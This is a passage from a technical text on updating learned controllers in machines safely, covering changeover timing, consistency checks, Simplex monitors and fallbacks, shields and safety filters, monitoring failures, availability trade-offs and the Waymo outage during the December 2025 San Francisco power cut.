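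4. **Confirm it.** The software checks the version, permissions, transferred memory and first outputs, and whether the new controller can handle the machine's present physical state.
5. **Release control.** The new configuration takes over, and the old one stops issuing commands at the same moment.

Restarting the whole system would be simpler, but it interrupts the work and can erase the memory. *System Support for Online Reconfiguration* (Soules, Appavoo and colleagues, 2003) describes how an operating system can replace its own components while they are active. Telschig's method changes control software that runs on several connected computers, and it keeps any loss of quality within a known limit while it transfers time-critical state. He tried it on a minimal control system and a demonstration factory and found it feasible, but his prototype still needed work to reach shorter control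 cycles.

The time limit depends on how long the machine can manage without a working controller. Suppose the parcel robot holds its last steering command during the change, and engineers have shown that this is safe for 300 milliseconds, in which it travels 60 cm. If the five steps take at most 20, 40, 60, 80 and 10 milliseconds, they fit easily into that time. But the last step could fail after 210 milliseconds, so the fallback must be able to take over within the remaining 90. In general,

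t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t_f ≤ T,

where t₁ to t₅ are the longest times for the steps, t_f is the longest time the fallback needs to take over, and T is the time the machine can safely wait. Loading the new network before the quiet point would save up to 60 milliseconds. Tests may never produce the longest times, so engineers need to calculate them. Da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues (2019), in *Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis*, do this for aircraft systems that move functions from a failed component to a working one.

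If a step fails before the release, the old configuration still has its memory and can resume if it is still safe. After the release, that memory soon becomes out of date, so the fallback should take over. If the change was a response to a fault, the system cannot return to the faulty configuration and has to move to a simpler one. In the earlier theory of fail-stop computers, recovery had to complete the interrupted action. Knight allows recovery to complete a different action, so the system can guarantee that it will reach a safe configuration in a fixed time, rather than only that it will finish eventually.

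The rest of the system may keep working between steps, so each intermediate arrangement has to stay safe however many operations happen before the next step. *Reasoning about Reconfigurations of Distributed Systems* shows how developers can check this less often. If a series of steps only removes parts, they need to check only at the beginning, and if it only adds parts, only at the end. *Using Model-Checking Techniques for Component-Based Systems with Reconfigurations* (Hufflen, 2015) presents a way to check before deployment that a property holds throughout a sequence of reconfigurations.

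### Inconsistent configurations and the way back

When only one component changes, the others may no longer fit it. In *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, Feiler and Li (1998) call a configuration *inconsistent* if at least one pair of connected components does not fit together. They studied systems built on the Simplex architecture, in which each component can switch between several variants.

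In a laboratory example, two upright pendulums carry a rod on their tips. Each pendulum has a controller that keeps it balanced, and a coordinator keeps the two aligned by sending target positions to the controllers. The coordinator and both controllers each have a safety variant, a baseline variant and an upgrade. A controller's safety variant only stops its pendulum from falling and ignores the target positions.

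Suppose all three components are running their baseline variants when one controller switches to its safety variant. The coordinator still sends targets to both pendulums, but only one moves as instructed, so they drift out of alignment. Without further planning, the coordinator reacts only after it detects the misalignment. Ten of the 27 possible combinations of variants are inconsistent because they combine a baseline or upgraded coordinator with at least one controller in its safety variant.

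Feiler and Li find such combinations before the system runs. Developers state what each variant requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and the analysis checks whether the guarantees meet the requirements. For example, the baseline controller accepts a new target every 200 milliseconds, no more than 5 cm from the last one. A coordinator that sent targets 8 cm apart would be inconsistent with the controller, even if it used the right units and data format.

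The analysis also works out paths from inconsistent configurations to consistent ones. In the example, the coordinator switches the healthy pendulum to following the recovering one. If there are several paths, the system can choose the one with the fewest steps or the smallest loss of performance. If another component fails on the way, the software checks whether the path already includes the necessary change and, if not, looks for a new one.

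The components often cannot all switch at the same time. A task that runs every 20 milliseconds and one that runs every 200 start together only once every 200 milliseconds. Feiler and Li point out that physical systems respond with a delay, so they can tolerate an inconsistent configuration for a limited time. The pendulums, for instance, don't drift out of line immediately.

The method depends on the developers' statements being true, because the analysis does not check that the code fulfils them. Feiler and Li rely on the Simplex safeguards to catch the remaining errors during operation. A coordinator that learns while in use may stop fulfilling a statement that was true at delivery, so developers have to limit its outputs or repeat the check after each update. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (Stoller, Jayasankar and Liu, 2025) presents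 a more recent method, in which an algorithm uses a model of the system and its resilience requirements to generate the initial configurations and the rules for reconfiguring after failures and recoveries.

### How long to wait between switches

A new controller can be consistent with every other component and still be unable to handle the machine's current position and speed. Engineers use an energy-like function V to find the recoverable set, and they can use the same function to tell when a switch is safe.

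Suppose x is the robot's distance from its path in metres and y is its heading error in radians. The old controller has the function V₁ = 4x² + y², and the new one has V₂ = x² + 4y². Each controller is safe as long as its function is at most 1. A robot that is on the path but has a heading error of 0.8 radians has a V₁ of 0.64, so the old controller is safe there. But its V₂ is 2.56, which is far outside the region where the new controller is safe.

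For these two functions, a switch in either direction can multiply V by up to 4. Software that has access only to the current controller's V must therefore wait until V is at most 0.25, so that V cannot exceed 1 after the switch.

While one controller stays in charge, suppose that V decays at a rate of 0.5 per second. If V starts at 1, its value after t seconds is e^(−0.5t), so the software needs

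e^(−0.5t) ≤ 1/4, or t ≥ ln 4/0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds.

After the switch, V may be back at 1, so the next switch must also come at least 2.8 seconds later. Engineers call this minimum interval the *dwell time*. If each switch can multiply V by μ and V decays at the rate λ, the dwell time is (ln μ)/λ.

If the software waited only 2 seconds, V would fall from 1 to 0.37 and could then jump to 1.47, which is unsafe. If it waited 4 seconds, V would fall to 0.14 and could then jump only to 0.54. The first switch needs the same care as later ones, because V may be anywhere up to 1 when the software requests that switch.

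The rule can be unnecessarily strict. A robot that is half a metre from the path but has no heading error has a V₁ of 1 and a V₂ of only 0.25, so it could switch at once. Software that calculates the new controller's V directly can allow this. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* takes a similar approach to switching between fallback controllers. Another fallback may take over only if it is certain to recover from the robot's predicted state and has a shorter maximum recovery time than the current one, which prevents endless switching. The robot returns control to the learned controller once V has fallen below a set fraction of its limit, without a fixed waiting time.

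Disturbances make the wait longer. If bumps in the pavement add 0.05 to V every second, V approaches 0.1 instead of zero, and it takes 3.6 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.25. If they add 0.15 every second, V approaches 0.3 and never falls to 0.25, so the robot has to slow down or stop before it can change controllers.

In an emergency, the robot may not be able to wait 2.8 seconds. If it must be able to switch at any moment, the old controller has to keep V at or below 0.25 at all times. Because V depends on the squares of the errors, this halves the largest distance and heading errors allowed.

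### Calculating the risk of a change during operation

Some configurations arise only when separate systems connect, so nobody can analyse them beforehand. Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and colleagues (2012), in *Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration*, calculate the risk of a new configuration before the system enters it. Their example is a convoy of self-driving cars that travel close together to save energy. When a car asks to join, the method works as follows:

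1. Each car sends one chosen computer its present configuration, its rules for changing that configuration, and a model of how errors spread from one component to the next.
2. The computer works out every configuration that the cars could reach within a fixed number of changes, including those in which only one side of a connection exists.
3. For each of these, it calculates the probability of each hazard and multiplies it by a number for the severity of the resulting accident.
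4. If the highest risk exceeds the acceptable limit, the software blocks the change that would lead to that configuration.

The software cannot block every change. For instance, the car has to reconfigure when a component fails. Engineers therefore mark which changes the software may block. If an unavoidable change could lead to an unsafe configuration, the software blocks the last blockable change before it.

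In the example, Car 1 has two speed sensors, each with a 0.00005 probability of failing. If either fails, the car may drive at the wrong speed, so the probability of this hazard is about 0.0001. The car is empty, so a collision has a severity of 1 and a risk of 0.0001, which is below the acceptable limit of 0.0005. Car 2 has less reliable sensors, which give it a 0.001 probability of driving at the wrong speed.

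In the convoy, Car 2 would send Car 1 a reference speed, so an error in any of the four sensors could affect Car 1. The probability that Car 1 drives at the wrong speed would rise to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011.

Car 2 carries four passengers, so the severity of a collision is now 4 and the risk is 0.0044. That is nearly nine times the limit, so the software blocks the connection. Priesterjahn and colleagues print the last two results ten times too large, but the error doesn't change the decision.

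The example also shows a weakness in refusing the connection, which protects Car 1 but not the four passengers in Car 2. Car 2 alone already has a risk of 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, eight times the limit. Priesterjahn and colleagues left proactive switching to less risky configurations for future work.

The calculation also covers only known hazards, and engineers have to build the error models by hand. A car from another manufacturer has to supply its own model, which may be wrong. Looking further ahead quickly increases the amount of computation. With five possible changes at each step, six steps give up to 15,625 sequences, though the software saves work by treating identical configurations as one. Priesterjahn and colleagues report no computing times. Their example also leaves out timing, so it does not show whether the cars are far enough apart when they connect.

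Learned components pose another difficulty, because the method needs a probability of failure for each component. Suppose that Car 1 replaces its sensors with a learned speed estimator that has completed 3,000 trips without an error. By the calculation used for testing candidates, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.001 per trip. If the acceptable limit of 0.0005 also applied per trip, a cautious analysis would have to block the estimator even in an empty car. The empty car would need about 6,000 error-free trips, and a car with four passengers would need about 24,000. The next update to the estimator would need new evidence.

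## Monitoring the updated system and switching to the fallback

An update can pass every test, take over smoothly and still go wrong a week later in a situation that no test included. Something has to watch the updated controller while it works and take control away from it in time. The usual design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, in this case the learned one
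- a simple, verified controller, which is the fallback
- a monitor that decides at regular intervals which of the two controls the machine

The learned controller continues to operate the machine as long as the fallback could still bring the machine to safety after whatever the controller does next. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) treats the learned controller as a black box, so its proof holds for any controller, including one that an update has changed.

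### A way to upgrade running software

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the first half of the 1990s, originally as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve the product. The improvement needed only simple changes to the control program, but the technician who wrote the program had left. The last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to install the improvement.

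The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority output. This doesn't help with design errors, because every copy contains them. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the *upgrade paradox*. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two, the system follows the new version even when a bug makes its output wrong.

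Simplex avoids the paradox by checking the state of the plant instead of comparing the computers' outputs. Two controllers may give different commands as long as both meet the requirements. In the three-computer version, one computer controls the plant and the other two check that it obeys the rules. Once they can detect a violation, they replace the controlling computer within twice the longest sampling period in the group. If that period is 20 milliseconds, the change takes at most 40 milliseconds.

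Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a personal computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, and let them insert any bug they liked into the application. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it, though they didn't say how many trials they ran. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (1998).

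The same protection works whether a programmer or a learning algorithm wrote the new version. But a programmer might deliver an upgrade twice a year, while a learning controller may change every day, so the monitor would have much more to do.

### Deriving the switching rule

The monitor checks the machine only at intervals, so it has to allow for what could happen before the next check. The learned controller may keep control for another period only if the machine would still be in the recoverable set at the end of it, even if the controller gave the worst possible command throughout. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still recover the machine.

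Take the vehicle that needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate by up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the following happens:

1. During the period, the vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 m.
2. Its speed rises to 10.3 m/s.
3. From that speed, the fallback needs 10.3 × 0.5 + 10.3²/(2 × 5) ≈ 15.8 m to stop.

The vehicle therefore needs about 16.8 m of clear road for the learned controller to keep control. In general, the rule is

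d ≥ vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)t + (v + bT)²/(2a),

where T is the monitoring period and b is the greatest acceleration the learned controller can command. As before, v is the speed, d the distance to the obstacle, t the fallback's reaction time and a its braking.

If the vehicle starts in the recoverable set, this rule keeps it there. The learned controller may continue only if the state will still be recoverable at the next check, so if that check fails, the fallback takes over from a recoverable state.

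The threshold depends heavily on timing. If the monitor checked only every half second, the vehicle would need 24.4 m. The 16.8 m is also enough only if the vehicle stops accelerating as soon as the monitor triggers the switch. If the learned controller's last command stayed in effect during the fallback's half-second reaction time, the vehicle would need 20.5 m. The monitor should therefore be able to cut the drive power itself.

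Planning for the worst command is more cautious than necessary when the learned controller is about to brake. Maderbacher and colleagues instead have the monitor check the command the controller proposes. The monitor computes every state the machine could reach by the end of the control cycle and accepts the command only if all of them are recoverable. By the same formula, a vehicle that holds its speed for the next 0.1 seconds needs 16.0 m to stop, while one that slows at 3 m/s² needs 15.2 m. This gives a controller that proposes safer commands more freedom, but the machine must carry out exactly the command that the monitor checked.

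### Shields and other corrections

Unlike a switch to the fallback, a shield blocks or replaces only a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge of the next one. Galesloot and colleagues built theirs from old records, but if the machine has a limited number of states, software can also compute a shield from a model of the machine and its safety rules:

1. Mark every hazardous state as lost.
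2. Mark a state as lost if every action available there could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until it finds no more lost states.
4. During operation, block every action that could lead to a lost state.

Suppose the parcel robot moves towards the kerb on a grid. Each turn, it can change its speed by one square per turn before it moves. It rolls into the road if its distance from the kerb falls to zero. At a distance of 5 squares and a speed of 2, it could speed up to 3 and would then be 2 squares from the kerb. That isn't yet a hazard, but the robot would roll into the road on the next turn even if it slowed to 2, so the shield blocks speeding up. The robot may hold its speed, because it would then be 3 squares away and could slow to 1 and then stop.

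For machines that move continuously, a *safety filter* changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe. If the vehicle has 16.5 m of clear road and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter could reduce this to about 1.9 m/s². A Simplex monitor based on the worst possible command would have switched to the fallback.

Such small corrections disturb the machine's work less than a full switch, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes several drawbacks. A filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for some machines it is hard to guarantee that the filter will finish in time. It may also find no safe command. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and valves.

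*Blending* avoids sudden jumps by mixing the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight near the edge of the safe region. But the mixture can be worse than either command. If the learned controller steers left round a bollard and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands drives the vehicle straight into it.

A correction can also mislead a controller that keeps learning. If the robot records only that it tried to speed up and arrived safely, the controller may conclude that speeding up was a good choice. The robot should record both the proposed command and the one it carried out.

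### Retraining the controller and returning control

A controller that has made a dangerous mistake is likely to repeat it if it regains control unchanged. *Neural Simplex* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) retrains the learned controller while the fallback runs the system, then gives control back to the retrained controller.

For the return to be safe, the machine's state only has to satisfy the switching rule, because the monitor keeps watching afterwards. But a return that satisfies only this rule could lead to another switch within a fraction of a second. The system should therefore meet stricter conditions:

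- The machine is well inside the recoverable set. For instance, the vehicle might need 25 m of clear road at 10 m/s instead of 16.8 m.
- In a simulation from the present state, the retrained controller does not trigger the monitor within a set time.
- The retrained controller has passed the usual tests for a candidate, including tests for catastrophic forgetting.
- The mistake came from the controller, and not from a broken sensor or a damaged machine. Training on false readings would make the controller worse.

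The usual rules for a changeover also apply, including the minimum waiting time between switches. Testing a retrained network may take days, so the fallback must be able to keep the machine safe for that long. A robot can stay parked during testing, but an aircraft may have to finish its flight on the fallback. The aircraft's software could return control to the old version once the state is safe, but that version could make the same mistake again.

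### Two experiments with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built Simplex systems for a pendulum and a rover. In both, the neural network and the safety software run on the same chip, but a program called a *hypervisor* separates them and gives each its own processors and memory. Only the safety software can command the motors. If the network crashes or an attacker takes over its part of the chip, the monitor and fallback should keep working. This separation helps prevent a learner from slowing down or corrupting its own fallback, although a power failure could still disable both.

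The first machine was a *Furuta pendulum*, a rod that swings freely from the end of a rotating arm. The controller turns the arm to keep the rod upright. A network with 769 parameters, trained by the team in simulation, sent a new command every 4 milliseconds. The fallback was a simple linear controller. The monitor combined the two angles and their speeds into an instability index, which is zero when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region the team treated as recoverable. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. Because the index depends on the squares of the errors, the errors had to shrink to about a third of their size at the edge before the network regained control.

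When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to destabilise it. The monitor switched to the fallback, which rebalanced the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

The monitor did not follow the full switching rule, because it checked only the present state and did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw a single command carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They also tested the edge of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable states, but they note that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

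The timing was also tight. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds under the deadline, and a slower one could easily occur in longer use. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's output is fresh, so that a late answer can trigger the fallback.

The second machine was a rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. Ten times a second, a laser scanner measured the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. The network used these three distances to steer, and the safety software used them to define three zones. In the outer zone the software limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone to 1 m/s. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to approve the restart.

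The team drove the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved and entered the outer zones, but it reached the end without an emergency stop.

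These tests show that the mechanism can work on real machines, but they are only weak evidence of how often it fails. The team chose the rover's zones by experiment because its wheels slipped too much for a reliable calculation, and a more slippery floor could need larger zones. They also kept the side zones small so that the rover would not stop constantly in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified the small side zones by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Three members of the team disclose that they hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

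### Proving more states recoverable during operation

The calculated recoverable set is usually smaller than the true one, so the monitor often calls in the fallback when there is no need. Maderbacher and colleagues let the software enlarge the known set while the machine runs. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the software does the following:

1. It computes where the fallback would take the machine from the new state. If the machine would avoid every hazard and either return to the known set or stay in a new safe region, the software adds these states to the set and accepts the command.
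2. If that fails, it looks for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that would bring the machine back to the known set. If it can prove that one works, it adds the patch to the fallback.
3. If it finds no patch either, the fallback takes over.

In the simplest example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the software first proves the fallback safe only when x is between −1 and 2. The learned controller aims for the highest possible x. When it tries to raise x to 4, the software proves that the fallback can recover from there. At 6 the fallback would fail because it would let x rise past 8, so the software adds a patch that lowers x for two steps. Another patch extends the proven safe region to 8.

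The method can also enforce deadlines, which Gordon's rechecks of changed plans could not. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, neither level may exceed 0.8 m. If the second tank falls to 0.12 m, the system has to refill it to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. When the controller never added water, the fallback took over only at the last moment it could still meet the deadline. With a controller that always added water, control switched rapidly back and forth while the tanks were nearly full.

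Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The fallback steered the car to the middle of the road and stopped it. The software needed many proofs in the first lap but only about 40 in each later lap, because by then it had covered most of the states that the learned controller visited.

Each proof covers a small area around the new state, and the size of that area affects both the number of extensions needed and how often the system switches to the fallback. In one test of 15,000 control cycles, the smallest setting needed 2,945 successful extensions and triggered the fallback 123 times. A setting four times as large needed only 803 extensions but triggered the fallback 268 times, because a larger area is more likely to contain a state the software cannot prove safe.

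On a desktop computer, the software took about 10 milliseconds to decide whether to switch and up to a second to prove an extension. A real car travels a long way in a second, so it would have to use the fallback during the proof or save the new states for later analysis. Patching the fallback took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, and the team recommends doing it in simulation before deployment. The car in the model could also change speed instantly, which no real car can do. The proof applies to the model, so an error in the model could now affect the fallback as well.

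The design with several fallbacks in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, from October 2026, avoids these delays because engineers do the slow calculations beforehand. On a robot whose learned controller had been trained to imitate recorded driving, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which was less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so if engineers set the switching threshold using the average, the system would switch much too late.

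### How monitoring fails

The monitor can switch to the fallback too late if it misses a check or uses old sensor readings. Suppose the vehicle passes a check with exactly 16.8 m of clear road and the monitor then misses the next one. If the learned controller accelerates throughout, the fallback takes over 0.1 seconds too late and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s. One sign of late switching is that the state has already left the recoverable set when the fallback takes over. Another is that the vehicle stops closer to obstacles than the calculation predicts. A separate timer can catch a stopped monitor by applying the brakes whenever the monitor fails to report.

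The system can switch rapidly back and forth if the monitor returns control at the same threshold at which it takes it away, because a learned controller that persists in the same behaviour can trigger the monitor again almost immediately. Each changeover can also fail. If one in 100,000 does, as in the earlier example from aviation, and the vehicle switches to its fallback five times a second, a failure will occur on average after about five and a half hours of such driving. The number of switches per minute shows the problem. A stricter threshold for returning control, like the pendulum's, reduces the switching, and so does a minimum waiting time before the learned controller takes over again. This waiting time must not delay an urgent switch to the fallback.

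The rover's network and monitor can share an error in perception because both use the same three distances. If the laser passes through a glass door, the network steers the rover towards the door and the monitor doesn't intervene. Nesti and colleagues argue that missing an obstacle would typically require a malfunction or deliberate interference, but they still recommend a separate check for sensor faults. A monitor with this weakness may look excellent in the records because it rarely intervenes and never conflicts with the network. Engineers should look for collisions or near misses in which the monitor didn't intervene, and for conflicts between the laser and other evidence, such as a bumper that registers contact while the laser shows a clear path. A second kind of sensor helps if the same conditions don't cause both to fail.

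A switching threshold can become outdated when the fallback's performance changes. The worn brakes in the earlier example slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², so the threshold should rise from 16.8 m to 19.4 m. A monitor that still uses 16.8 m will switch too late every time, even though its software works correctly. Because the fallback seldom runs, nobody may notice until an emergency. To check for this, the parcel robot could brake hard on an empty stretch every morning and compare the result with the model.

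Updates can make all four failures more dangerous. If a new version needs intervention 20 times as often as the old one and each intervention is equally likely to fail, accidents also become 20 times as frequent. A sudden rise in interventions is therefore a reason to roll back the update, even if every intervention so far has succeeded. False alarms also add to the number of interventions and reduce service, so developers should check which interventions were necessary.

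### A fallback for a machine that has changed

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) deals with a machine that suffers physical damage and a software failure at the same time. In one example, a cart balances a pendulum, and damage to the cart's wheels increases the friction. The original fallback and its recoverable set may no longer be right for the damaged cart.

RSimplex adds an *uncertainty monitor*, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model. Suppose the model predicts that a command will accelerate the cart at 2 m/s², but it accelerates at only 1.4 m/s², perhaps because of damage. The monitor smooths its estimate so that a brief bump is not mistaken for a fault, but smoothing also delays detection. With a smoothing time constant of 0.2 seconds and an alarm threshold of 0.3 m/s², the monitor takes about 0.14 seconds to detect this difference. Wang and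 colleagues prove that the estimate is equally accurate whatever commands the main controller sends, so the monitor can still detect damage if that controller's software fails.

The system switches to the fallback if the estimate exceeds its threshold or if the machine is about to leave the safe region. The fallback compensates for the changed behaviour, and Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps the machine within a known distance of an ideal model. Engineers reduce the safe region by that distance. For instance, if the pavement ends 0.8 m from the robot's path and the robot may deviate from the ideal model by 0.2 m, the ideal model has to stay within 0.6 m of the path. A possible deviation of 0.8 m would leave no safe region. Several alternative fallbacks can make the region larger.

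The proof requires engineers to know in advance how large the effects of damage can be, which is hard for unforeseen damage. It also requires a minimum time between failures, but a collision can break several parts at once. Wang and colleagues assume that sensors and actuators do not fail, so the proof does not cover the vehicle with worn brakes. It also does not cover the robot that can no longer recognise a repainted kerb, because the robot's motion still matches the model and the uncertainty monitor has nothing to detect. In these cases engineers have to verify a new fallback, and until then a machine that can stop should stay parked.

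## Counting the loss of function and availability

Engineers can protect people by parking a robot until they have verified a new fallback, but the robot delivers no parcels in the meantime. A working robot also loses some service, because its monitor sometimes triggers the fallback when nothing is wrong. Knight assumed that people would accept occasional reduced function. Designers have to estimate how much function the system loses before they can judge whether people will accept it.

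### Estimating availability

Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second, and each check has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so false alarms send the system to its fallback 0.36 times an hour, or once every 2.8 hours. If each return to the learned controller takes 6 minutes, the system alternates between 2.78 hours of full function and 0.1 hours in the fallback. Its availability is 2.78/2.88, or about 96.5 per cent. In general,

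A = 1/(1 + λr),

where λ is the number of switches per hour of full function and r is the time in hours that each return takes. The formula gives these availabilities:

| False alarms | Return in 30 seconds | Return in 6 minutes | Return in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 checks | 99.97% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 99.7% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 97.1% | 73.5% | 35.7% |

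A slightly stricter threshold can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the random errors in a vehicle's distance readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the vehicle normally keeps 43 cm more clear road than the threshold requires. About one check in 100,000 then gives a false alarm. Making the threshold 6 cm stricter raises this to about one in 10,000 and reduces availability from 96.5 to 73.5 per cent.

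In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because glare or dust can disturb a sensor for several seconds. If false readings come in runs of 20, the same number of false readings causes only one switch every 56 hours. But if the glare is still there when the learned controller returns, the fallback has to take over again. Engineers should therefore count the switches in real operation. Justified alarms also reduce availability. If the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once every ten hours, λ rises from 0.36 to 0.46 and availability falls to 95.6 per cent.

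### Three kinds of cost

Availability reflects only how long the system spends in the fallback. The loss of function also depends on how much less the system does during that time. If the availability is A and the fallback delivers a share q of the normal function, the system delivers on average a share A + (1 − A)q of its normal function. With an availability of 73.5 per cent, a robot whose fallback is to stop does 73.5 per cent of its normal work, while one that continues at half speed does about 87 per cent.

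The third loss comes from improvements that arrive late or never. Suppose an update would let the fleet of parcel robots make 2 per cent more deliveries than its present 10,000 a day. If testing takes 30 days, the fleet loses about 6,000 deliveries, even though every robot is fully available during that time. The delay can also reduce safety. If the fleet has one accident in 100,000 trips and the update would halve that rate, a 30-day delay causes 1.5 additional accidents on average. Limits on learning can make the loss permanent by ruling out the better behaviour.

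### Deciding whether the cost is acceptable

Designers can set a minimum level of service before they test the system, just as they set acceptance rules for an update. They should also compare the full system with one that runs the fallback all the time. If the difference is small, the learned controller adds risk and expense for little benefit.

A stricter threshold also has to prevent more harm than its extra stops cause. Suppose it reduces accidents from one in 100,000 hours to one in 1,000,000, but raises false alarms from 0.36 to 3.6 an hour. Over 100,000 hours, it prevents 0.9 accidents and adds 324,000 stops. If more than one in 360,000 of these extra stops causes an equally serious accident, perhaps because the driver behind brakes too late, the stricter threshold makes the system more dangerous.

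### Measured trade-offs

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, measured how much function a real robot hand lost when a learned filter corrected its movements to avoid drops. The filter offers no formal guarantee. The hand had to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass into requested positions. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, it attempted the same 1,200 goals with and without the filter. The filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. The hand missed 44 more goals and had 12 fewer drops, or nearly four extra missed goals for each drop avoided. When the team halved the permitted error, that ratio rose to more than eight.

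Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a drop is. In these tests, the team reset the hand after a drop and carried on. If the first drop had ended the work, the filter would have increased output, because with it the hand reached about 43 goals before its first drop or the end of a 50-goal run, compared with 32 without it.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They stopped training one learned controller early so that it would behave badly. On a square track, their results were:

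| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained controller alone | 0.805 m/s | 2.75 m |
| Undertrained controller with monitor and fallback | 0.500 m/s | 0.94 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.54 m |
| Standard controller without learning | 0.949 m/s | 0.73 m |

The monitor and fallback kept the robot within its limit, but the learned controller made it only 2 per cent faster than the fallback alone. A fully trained controller in the same arrangement was no faster. One reason was that the fallback always kept control for at least 12.45 seconds before returning it, the longest recovery time in the team's simulations. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels about 6.2 m in that time, and the straights between corners were only 7.5 or 10 m long. The standard controller was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit, so there was no reason to use learning on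 this track.

Some of the lost performance comes from controllers that never learned to work with a safeguard. In a human-robot transport task, *SAGE* (2026) reports that a safety filter reduced the time steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, while task success fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. Direct filtering also lowered rewards during training and led to more dropped loads, which is evidence that a safeguard can hinder learning. A training method designed around the filter raised success to 71.0 per cent and reduced collisions further, without relaxing the filter.

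A study can also fail to detect a real loss of function. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield for robots whose controllers turn images and instructions into movements. Collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of episodes, and task success was 61.4 per cent with the shield and 62.9 per cent without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points.

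### The San Francisco power cut

These experiments count stops by one machine at a time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) also reports that about a third of the city lost power, and describes videos of cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

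Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic signals, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

Some of the stops held up emergency crews, according to the city. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that the effects of the cars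 are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

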